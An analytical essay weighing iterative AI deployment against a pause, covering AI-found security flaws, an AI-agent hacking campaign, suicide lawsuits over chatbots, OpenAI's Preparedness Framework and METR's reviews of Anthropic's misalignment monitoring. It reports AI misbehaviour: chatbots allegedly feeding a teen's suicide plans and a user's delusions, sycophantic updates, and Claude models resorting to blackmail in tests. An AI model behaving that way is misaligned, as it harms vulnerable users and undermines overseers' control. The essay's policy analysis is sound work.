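Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, or adapt so that the next one does less damage. For job losses, these could be monitoring which occupations are at risk, unemployment insurance, retraining, and lifelong learning. They found little evidence about how well resilience measures work against AI risks, partly because most are new.

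Spending on adaptation is also small compared with investment in AI itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in total for projects on protecting societal systems, and Anthropic has offered $10 million for research on economic effects. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes this covers. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, which builds data centres, involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. Bengio and colleagues argue that resilience gets too little investment because its benefits spread across everyone, while developers bear only part of the losses when something goes wrong.

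### Defenders first

Computer security is the clearest test of the claim that society adapts as AI is released, because people can count the flaws, repairs and break-ins. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that AI's scores on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it would soon give vetted defenders access to stronger capabilities.

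Anthropic went further on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws the model had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to repair their systems before other developers released similar models without safeguards.

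OpenAI objected to such a narrow release. In its April plan, it argued that "attackers will not wait", that existing models were already useful to criminals, and that many hospitals, utilities and local governments also needed protection. It proposed "controlled acceleration", which would give more users access, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful models.

By August OpenAI had two tiers of access for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, on a test of advanced security requests, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% and the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95%. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that the company was extending its own programme to about 150 more organisations. In October Anthropic moved to a tiered system like OpenAI's, with three levels of access.

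Both programmes found flaws much faster than people could fix them. By Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers, and progress there was much slower:

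| Flaws in open-source software | Found by the model | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity, 22 May | 6,202 | 530 | 75 |
| All severities, 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| All severities, about five months after launch | 26,153 | about 2,550 | 202 or 421 |

The May figures for all severities also appear in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The last row comes from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an outside count for the security company VulnCheck. Garrity could not reconcile the 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed list with the 421 listed on its dashboard.

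The model's findings also needed checking. Outside firms and Anthropic examined 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed that 91% were real but only 62% were that severe. Garrity found a bigger gap among flaws that maintainers had rated themselves. Claude had rated 91.5% of those flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, though Mozilla's experience suggests that it was. He also criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had a reason to do so, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but outsiders could not check its largest claims.

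Companies repaired their own code more quickly. Anthropic reported that customers had used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that people had marked over 70,000 of its security tool's findings as fixed by June, and software had classified another 500,000 or so as fixed. These totals are hard to compare with Anthropic's because OpenAI does not divide them by severity. Microsoft's monthly security update fixed 206 flaws in June and a record 622 in July, according to CyberScoop.

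This is adaptation on a large scale, and weaker models could not have produced all of it. That counts in favour of building and using stronger systems. But a halt to public release would have allowed the same work. Only a few dozen organisations used Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's announcement prompted others to check their code with models they already had.

The backlog also shows that defenders had plenty of experience with the flaws AI could find but too little time to repair them. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw.

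### Whether attackers caught up

In the first half of 2026, attackers mostly had not taken advantage of the rise in published security flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that the number of published flaws rose by 45% on the previous six months, while the number that attackers had begun to use rose by 10%. Attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in earlier years. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws.

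One measure got worse, as the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Garrity nevertheless concluded that the danger had been real but modest, and that better models were so far helping defenders more than attackers. CyberScoop cautioned that the main programmes for finding flaws had begun only in April and May, so it was too early at the half-year to judge them.

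There were already signs of change. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company believed an attacker had used AI to develop a way to break in through a flaw nobody else knew about. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented that by finding it first.

A much larger attack came at the end of August. PaperCut, which makes print-management software, published a security warning on the 27th. Four days later, a criminal used hundreds of AI agents, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to attack customers who had not yet installed the fix. According to GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors attacks, the criminal started with an empty workspace, made the first break-in in under four hours, and later broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The campaign reached at least 395 organisations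 in 48 countries. The agents gained full control of only 12 victims' networks, and a standard firewall stopped them in at least one case, so ordinary precautions still helped.

The safeguards on American models did not prevent this attack, because the criminal used a different model. The main weakness of giving defenders access first is that their lead lasts only until someone releases a comparable system without restrictions. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments put China slightly less than a year from similar abilities, if it did not have them already. Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought the gap was shorter. He wrote in *The Defender’s Window* in August that models with published weights were only a few months behind in hacking ability. OpenAI's *A call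 for collective action on cyber defense* warned of a "limited window" to prepare.

By the autumn, AI was measurably changing how quickly people discovered flaws and attackers used them, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). In November Google reported an AI tool built to turn security patches into exploits (Laurente-Ticong, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, 2026). Such tools make each patch a risk to anyone who is slow to install it. When Mythos finds a flaw and a maintainer fixes it, some users may for a time be less safe than if nobody had noticed the flaw.

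Large software companies adapted to AI hacking within weeks because they had skilled staff and early access. The PaperCut attack hit education hardest, with 204 of the 440 compromised installations, probably because so many schools use the software. OpenAI had noted in April that many school districts could not operate advanced security models themselves, and planned to reach them through security firms and other intermediaries, but that help did not arrive in time for the schools that the criminal's agents entered.

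## Harms that cannot be undone, and the promise to stop in time

The correction claim is that failures that appear after release are small enough to repair. A company can often repair a system, but some of the harm the system has already done may be permanent. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made it flatter users, and most of those users had lost very little. If someone has died, a later update cannot help them, although the company and everyone else can still learn from the death. After a catastrophe that killed most people or left them permanently unable to control AI, nobody would be able to use the lesson.

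### Faults a company can reverse

The claim holds best for models hosted on the developer's own servers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 safety rules, accepts it even for misuse in biology and hacking. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, and people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone managed it on a large scale.

That reasoning is sound as long as someone is watching for problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a safeguard against help with biological weapons did not run on those chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, which limits the danger, but eleven months is a long gap in protection against one of the worst known misuses.

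The company must also be willing to withdraw a model, which is harder when customers like it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026. By then, several families had sued the company over deaths they linked to GPT-4o.

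### Deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the company had offered children a product designed to make them dependent. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument so early in the case and let most of the case proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

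Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his mother, given him information about suicide and offered to help write a note. They also alleged that OpenAI had cut short safety testing of GPT-4o to launch it ahead of a Google product. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT.

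Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California that month, four of them over suicides. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the suit alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his delusion that she was plotting against him. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filing. By early 2026 no court had decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

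It is hard to establish whether chatbots cause suicides. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that large, some people would have died even without a chatbot, and a chatbot may have helped others stay alive. A transcript can show that a model behaved terribly in one conversation, but we can't tell from the number of lawsuits whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides.

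OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, began sending some conversations with distressed users to its reasoning models, and worked on estimating users' ages. It reported that an update to GPT-5 had raised the share of acceptable answers on a difficult test about self-harm from 77% to 91%. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

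These corrections are real, but some could have come sooner. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. Two and a half years earlier, in February 2023, Microsoft had traced hostile replies from Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model, to long conversations. The industry had therefore learned of the weakness from a release, but nobody had acted on it thoroughly enough by the time OpenAI explained how it could affect people in crisis.

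The cases support better testing more than they support the 2023 pause proposal. GPT-4o came out 14 months after the letter proposing the pause, well after a six-month halt would have ended, and the proposal would have left existing chatbots in use. Requiring developers to test models in long simulated conversations with distressed users before release would have addressed the problem more directly.

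### Whether the public agreed

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan in 2025 that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public", and that no other industry could do the same. He also warned that a gradual rollout may expose people to harmful behaviour before the company has fully dealt with it.

Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, compared AI with other industries in an article for The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. Altman had just told developers that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to address AI's safety problems. Mizrahi replied that releasing a faulty product repeatedly does not in itself fix the faults. A drug company must first test a medicine on volunteers who have given informed consent, and may sell it only after showing that it is safe and effective. He wanted AI companies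 to carry the same burden of proof.

Drug companies also learn from wide use, since they keep studying a medicine's long-term effects after approval. Mizrahi's objection is therefore mainly that testing on volunteers should come before release to the public.

OpenAI replies that people choose to use its products and benefit from them. It wrote in 2023 that it believed in "empowering individuals to make their own decisions" within very wide limits, and that more use of AI would generally do good. A defender can add that a drug trial tests a treatment for a particular condition, whereas nobody can list in advance everything people will ask a chatbot to do. Trials also often take years, and by then a model would be obsolete and its potential users would have gone without it.

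The argument that users choose to take the risk is reasonable for an adult who understands the product, but weak for a child of 14. It does not apply to Suzanne Adams, whose estate alleges that another person's conversations with ChatGPT led to her death. Users also cannot knowingly accept a risk that the company has not yet discovered. OpenAI could meet part of the objection by testing more models on informed volunteers, as it said it would sometimes do after the sycophantic update. That would restrict release but not training, because lack of consent is an argument against training only where training itself endangers people outside the company.

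### Repeated small risks

For a failure that is final for everyone, a low risk per release can still add up. Suppose that each release has a probability *p* of causing an unrecoverable failure. It then has a probability of 1 − *p* of passing safely. If the releases are independent, the probability that *n* of them all pass safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one unrecoverable failure is

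1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1% and 20 releases, the result is about 18%. If the risk changes from one release to the next, the separate chances of safety have to be multiplied together instead:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the true risk. All four rows start at 1%.

| How the risk changes after each release | Risk of the 20th release | Risk of at least one unrecoverable failure in 20 |
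|---|---|---|
| It halves | about 0.000002% | about 2% |
| It falls by a tenth | about 0.14% | about 8% |
| It stays the same | 1% | about 18% |
| It grows by a fifth | about 32% | about 87% |

If the first release carries a 1% risk and the risk halves with each release after that, the total stays at about 2% however many follow, and nearly all of it comes from the first few. If the risk instead grows by a fifth each time, the 20th release alone is more dangerous than 20 releases at a constant 1%.

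The case for iterative deployment therefore depends on whether people learn to reduce risk faster than greater ability raises it. Suppose that greater ability by itself would make each system 50% more dangerous than the one before. Developers would then have to remove a third of each new system's risk to keep the risk per system constant. Spreading the same 20 releases over a longer period would not change the total risk unless people used the extra time to make each release safer.

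A record of safe releases is weaker evidence about the risk of irreversible harm than it may seem. If every release carried a 14% risk of catastrophe, a run of 20 safe releases would still happen about one time in 20. Such a run is enough to rule out very high risks with some confidence, but not a risk of 5% per release, which would be intolerable. The record also covers only past systems, and later ones may be more dangerous.

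The releases may not be independent. If a series of models share the same hidden flaw, they may all be safe or all be unsafe, and the total risk is then lower than the formula gives. But each success is also weaker evidence that the next model is safe, because the flaw may not have had a chance to cause harm yet.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and argues that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. On that view, *n* should include systems that a developer builds and uses without releasing them, as well as public releases. A halt to public release would leave the risk from internal use in place.

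### What OpenAI has promised to do

In 2023 OpenAI promised to change its plans if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, but it did not say how anyone would know when that had happened. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) turns part of that promise into rules. The rules cover severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

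OpenAI does not rely on the correction claim for these dangers. In a footnote to the framework, it calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new risks may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". Someone who opposes a pause because developers learn about safety from releases has to make the same exception or explain why OpenAI was wrong to make it.

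The framework sets two levels in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a biological threat without human help |
| Computer security | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
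| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI can release a model at the High level only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must protect the model from theft during development. If the model's hacking ability is High, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale.

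The Critical level restricts development as well as release. OpenAI's own rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which makes the rule a conditional pause on training. OpenAI first applied the level in 2026, to the hacking ability of its model Astra, and judged the model safe enough to release with added safeguards (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

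How well a conditional pause works depends on its trigger and the test for ending it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the company's directions on misuse as sensible but unclear about how much assurance would be enough. One of the triggers for self-improvement could also take effect too late. If OpenAI waited for three months of research at five times the 2024 speed before declaring a model Critical, the field's most capable systems would have advanced by 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. The framework has an earlier trigger, a research agent of superhuman ability, but people can disagree about whether a given agent qualifies.

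### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

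The committee's power has some legal backing. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the nonprofit's safety committee could stop a release even if the company's thresholds allowed it. The committee is a stronger check than the advisory group, but it can stop a release only if it learns of a danger in time and is willing to overrule the chief executive.

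The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another company releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other company.

The reason for such a clause is that if criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model, strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent less harm and still inconvenience honest customers. But the least careful developer then influences everyone else's standards. If each company only has to be somewhat safer than the worst one, all of them can meet that condition while overall safety declines.

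Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed steps that Anthropic had taken at a cost to its business, including support for California's SB 53, strict biological filters and the delay of Mythos.

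Amodei also defended the strategy behind these decisions, which is to raise standards across the industry by example. He believes a company's example has far more influence if the company is at the frontier. If he is right, Anthropic would lose influence over safety as well as income by halting unilaterally. The same belief gives it a standing reason to keep going, so its promises to stop are most doubtful when rivals are close behind.

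### Reasons to doubt the promise

In 2023 OpenAI pointed to two protections against commercial incentives. A cap on investors' returns was meant to keep it from risking "something potentially catastrophically dangerous" for profit, and a nonprofit could override commercial interests. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap but preserved the second protection, because the nonprofit kept control over board appointments.

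In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. He wrote this two weeks after leaving Anthropic, when he was about to join METR. He did not single out Anthropic, and thought it was partly luck that the company had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's with Hugging Face.

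Outsiders can compare a company's promise of computing power for safety research with what followed. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Nolan reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune the company never kept the pledge. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed at the time that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

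That same month, in a statement for a summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) said it would need to add time for safety testing before major launches. It had used more than 70 outside experts to look for risks in GPT-4o. But in July the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed some of the model's most important safety tests into about a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups now had days to test the newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

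OpenAI's answer is partly convincing. The framework it published that month provides for automated tests because the company was releasing models more often, and a small update may need little new testing. Less time therefore does not necessarily mean worse testing. But experts need time to attack a model in ways that nobody has automated. The sycophantic update, released within weeks of the Financial Times report, passed the automated tests, but some human testers felt uneasy about it.

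Brundage, in his dispute with OpenAI over GPT-2, objected to a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern. That standard works tolerably well for reversible faults, because the company can release a model, find the evidence and repair the damage. But if a failure can't be undone, the company might not have overwhelming evidence until the failure has already happened.

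OpenAI has since moved towards Brundage's position, at least for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls that an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as in those fields. Still, developers would have to justify continuing, whereas Brundage feared that critics would have to prove a reason to stop.

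The law now enforces some of these promises. Under California's SB 53, large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish or face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. They may change a framework if they publish the change and explain it. In May, OpenAI (2026) described how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and noted that parts of its Preparedness Framework go beyond what the law requires. A million dollars is a small sum for a frontier developer, so the threat of bad publicity may deter violations more than the fine does.

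### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Outsiders need to see a company's evidence to judge whether it should have stopped. METR has had unusual access to Anthropic's evidence. In a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted several weeks of public use without major incidents as a reason for greater confidence in the model. This is a fair example of learning from release, although those weeks are better evidence against frequent faults than against rare and catastrophic ones.

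In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It based this estimate partly on experience with earlier Claude models, which it argued makes a severe hidden fault in the new ones unlikely. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists the possibility that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

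METR published its assessment that October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

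The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and, to its credit, did neither. The finding is still a problem for the correction claim. If the models were safe mostly because they could not do enough damage, that protection will shrink as they improve, and the reviewers doubted that Anthropic would notice when it was gone.

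Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. Reasonable people can read the same evidence differently near a threshold. But outsiders have reason to worry about how a company will decide doubtful cases when crossing the threshold would put burdens on the company itself.

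In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the confidential material could help its competitors move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and publishing the details might well have sped up the race that worries both organisations. METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose how far they rested on the redacted evidence.

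In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes a problem that more access would not solve. Companies do not usually make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Until companies state in advance which results would make them stop, an auditor can check whether a developer followed its procedure, but not whether it should have stopped.

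## Would a pause leave the world less prepared?

The argument depends on the claim that a pause would lose the gains from release without bringing equal ones. Even if releases teach people a great deal, this could be false, because people would also learn during a pause. The two paths should be compared by how prepared people are when a dangerous system arrives. After a two-year halt to training, the world would have less experience of strong AI than if developers had carried on, but it would also have weaker AI to deal with. Researchers would have had two more years to work with existing systems before stronger ones arrived. Opponents of a pause therefore have to show that it would do harm that outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

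In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay for an online debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would leave the world less prepared. She wrote that safety research needs stronger models, that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended, and that less careful developers would ignore the pause and take the lead. OpenAI has never set out all three arguments together, but its texts support the first two.

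### Whether old models have more to teach

Engineers seldom get a complex system right the first time, so they need to watch it fail, correct it and try again. Belrose argued that a pause would interrupt this process by leaving alignment researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. Earlier that year, OpenAI wrote that its "best safety work has come from working with our most capable models", and that it often had to make progress on safety and capability together.

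As evidence, Belrose cited the years before GPT-3, which she called the last "pause". Alignment researchers then had no general AI system to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued online and ran a few toy experiments. She thought most of this work did little good, and some did harm because mistaken ideas became orthodox when nobody could test them. She expected the same to happen again if training stopped.

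The comparison with 2015 is not very close, because researchers then had nothing like GPT-4, which would have been available to study during a pause. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* that people could already learn "a huge amount" by studying existing models, a view he said he had not held a few years earlier. Alignment researchers told the blogger Scott Alexander much the same, according to *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). They already had enough work, and would have been happiest to understand existing models before the next generation came out. They granted that stronger models would probably improve their work, though not overwhelmingly. One of them thought the case for speed had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

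Later research supports both sides. In 2026, Kutasov and colleagues learned a good deal about safety training from Claude Sonnet 4, which was then about a year old. But nobody could have used GPT-4 to study how a model loses track of its instructions over a very long task, because GPT-4 could not work on its own for that long. Belrose had found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being much more aligned than it was. If she was right, its good behaviour was a poor guide to how later models would behave, since some Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests. That weakens her optimism about alignment but strengthens her case for studying stronger models.

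Experiments by Chen and colleagues showed that strong models have also become more useful as research assistants. A halt to training would keep that help from improving, a drawback that hardly mattered in 2023.

Researchers with a backlog of work would lose little in the first months of a pause and more as the backlog shrank. The argument from research is therefore much stronger against a ten-year pause than against a six-month one. It also applies mainly to pauses in training, since companies' own researchers would still have access to the most capable models if only releases were paused.

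### What time is good for

Some preparation takes months or years regardless of which models people have. AI laws and repairs to open-source software have been slow. Karnofsky thought that securing AI companies' systems against theft could take years, and that even decades might not be enough for all the protection he wanted.

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that even a short delay could be valuable. One year gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and people would need to use only a tiny fraction of them well for the delay to help. Relations between countries can improve in a year, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. A year's delay might therefore make a second one possible. Grace, who runs a research project on the future of AI, called her own support for slowing down a tentative guess.

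Alexander pointed out that OpenAI's wish for a gradual transition does not support going at full speed. A company that wanted society to adjust would release one system, then wait to release the next until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could. Instead, OpenAI helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot within three months of releasing ChatGPT. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to either.

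A defender of iterative deployment can reply that people may not use the time a pause gives them, and that governments largely ignored GPT-3. Alexander describes a related argument, which he does not accept, that a weaker AI might do something frightening but limited and finally prompt the world to respond. On this argument, it would be better for that to happen five years before the truly dangerous systems arrive than five months before. But by late 2026 governments had already been warned, and the overdue repairs and rules mostly needed time for people to work on them.

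### The jump at the end

An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or methods that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capability when the pause ends. If developers stop training stronger models but chip factories keep running, each company can later start a training run as large as it would have reached without the pause, skipping the steps in between. OpenAI and Belrose value those steps because people learn from each one. Belrose thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI lay in sudden jumps, since nobody would have time to correct a system far more capable than any before it.

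The research group Epoch AI, in *Trends in AI* (2026), estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a two-year pause would end in a 25-fold jump (5 × 5). The 90% confidence interval for annual growth is fourfold to sixfold, so the jump could be 16-fold to 36-fold. Its size depends even more on what happens to chips and how the pause ends. In the table, the largest training run at the start of the pause counts as 1, and each pause lasts two years.

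| Policy | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 |
| Training pauses, chips accumulate, no limit afterwards | 1 | 25 | 125 | 625 |
| Training and chip purchases both pause | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Training pauses, chips accumulate, limit rises fivefold at the end of the pause and every year after | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 |

A badly designed pause produces the second row, where a two-year delay is followed by a jump that makes up all the missed growth. If companies also stop buying chips, there is no jump and the whole curve shifts two years later. With a staged restart, each step is as large as a normal year's growth and the lasting delay is one year.

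At this growth rate, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have ended in a jump of about 2.2 times. That is half a year's normal growth at once, which seems a modest danger.

The figure of 25 probably overstates the overhang from chips alone, because part of the growth comes from running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has multiplied by about 1.4 each year. Without this lengthening, growth would be about 3.6 times a year, and the jump after two years would be about 13 times. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would grow about 11 times in two years. Companies barred from training might also buy fewer chips, though they would still need many to serve their customers and could switch some of these to training later.

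A 25-fold increase in computing power doesn't make a model 25 times as able, either. Belrose herself stressed that returns to computing power diminish fairly sharply. She took this as a reason to expect gradual progress, but it also makes an overhang less frightening. However, better training methods would accumulate during a pause along with chips. *Pause For Thought*, Alexander's later survey of the debate, suggests that a pause might slow the discovery of these methods only slightly, and companies would apply them all at once when it ended.

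Stopping chip purchases would be politically hard. Belrose noted that neither the 2023 letter nor the campaign group PauseAI proposed a ban on hardware research, and that people use the same kinds of chip for games and science. One reader of Karnofsky's essay argued that a hardware pause lasting more than ten years would in effect dismantle Nvidia, and that the public would not accept it. Two years without new purchases would do less damage, but chips would still improve if research on them continued. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, or grow 16-fold in a decade. Epoch AI now estimates growth of 49% a year, or about 54-fold in a decade and 2.2-fold in two years. So even the pause in the third row of the table would end in a small jump in computing power if companies could catch up on their purchases at once.

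The staged restart looks easier, and Karnofsky's ideal pause would end that way. Developers could take a further step once they knew how to do it with negligible risk of catastrophe, then pause again. He thought this might go on for decades. Belrose objected that the chips people could legally use would still improve faster during a phased restart than without a pause. That is true if the restart is meant to catch up with the old trend. Fivefold steps every six months, for example, would return developers to the trend a year after the pause ended, but one such step a year, as in the table, makes growth no faster than before.

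Her stronger objection is that governments would not keep to the schedule. In the last row, companies would own enough chips for a training run five times larger than the law allowed, and they would lobby to use them. If other countries were catching up, political pressure to lift all the limits quickly would grow. A government could therefore avoid an overhang in principle, but only by holding back companies that are ready to go faster, for years after it has announced that the pause is over.

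### Developers who do not stop

Belrose expected any real pause to leave out some countries. She predicted that the researchers least concerned about safety would join companies there, perhaps remotely, and that those countries' governments would invest heavily to leap ahead. She also thought illegal laboratories might rent computing power abroad. In a later discussion, someone suggested that a stopgap pause in some countries could lead to stronger international rules. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap does not mean a global one will follow, and asked whether the stopgap would be worse than no pause if none did.

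A country or company can pause alone only for about as long as its lead lasts. Estimates of the American lead over China vary with what people measure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the largest American site's. But OpenAI's Brockman thought in August 2026 that models with published weights were only a few months behind in hacking ability. If only American companies paused, they might therefore lose their lead in models within a year, though they would have far more chips with which to regain it.

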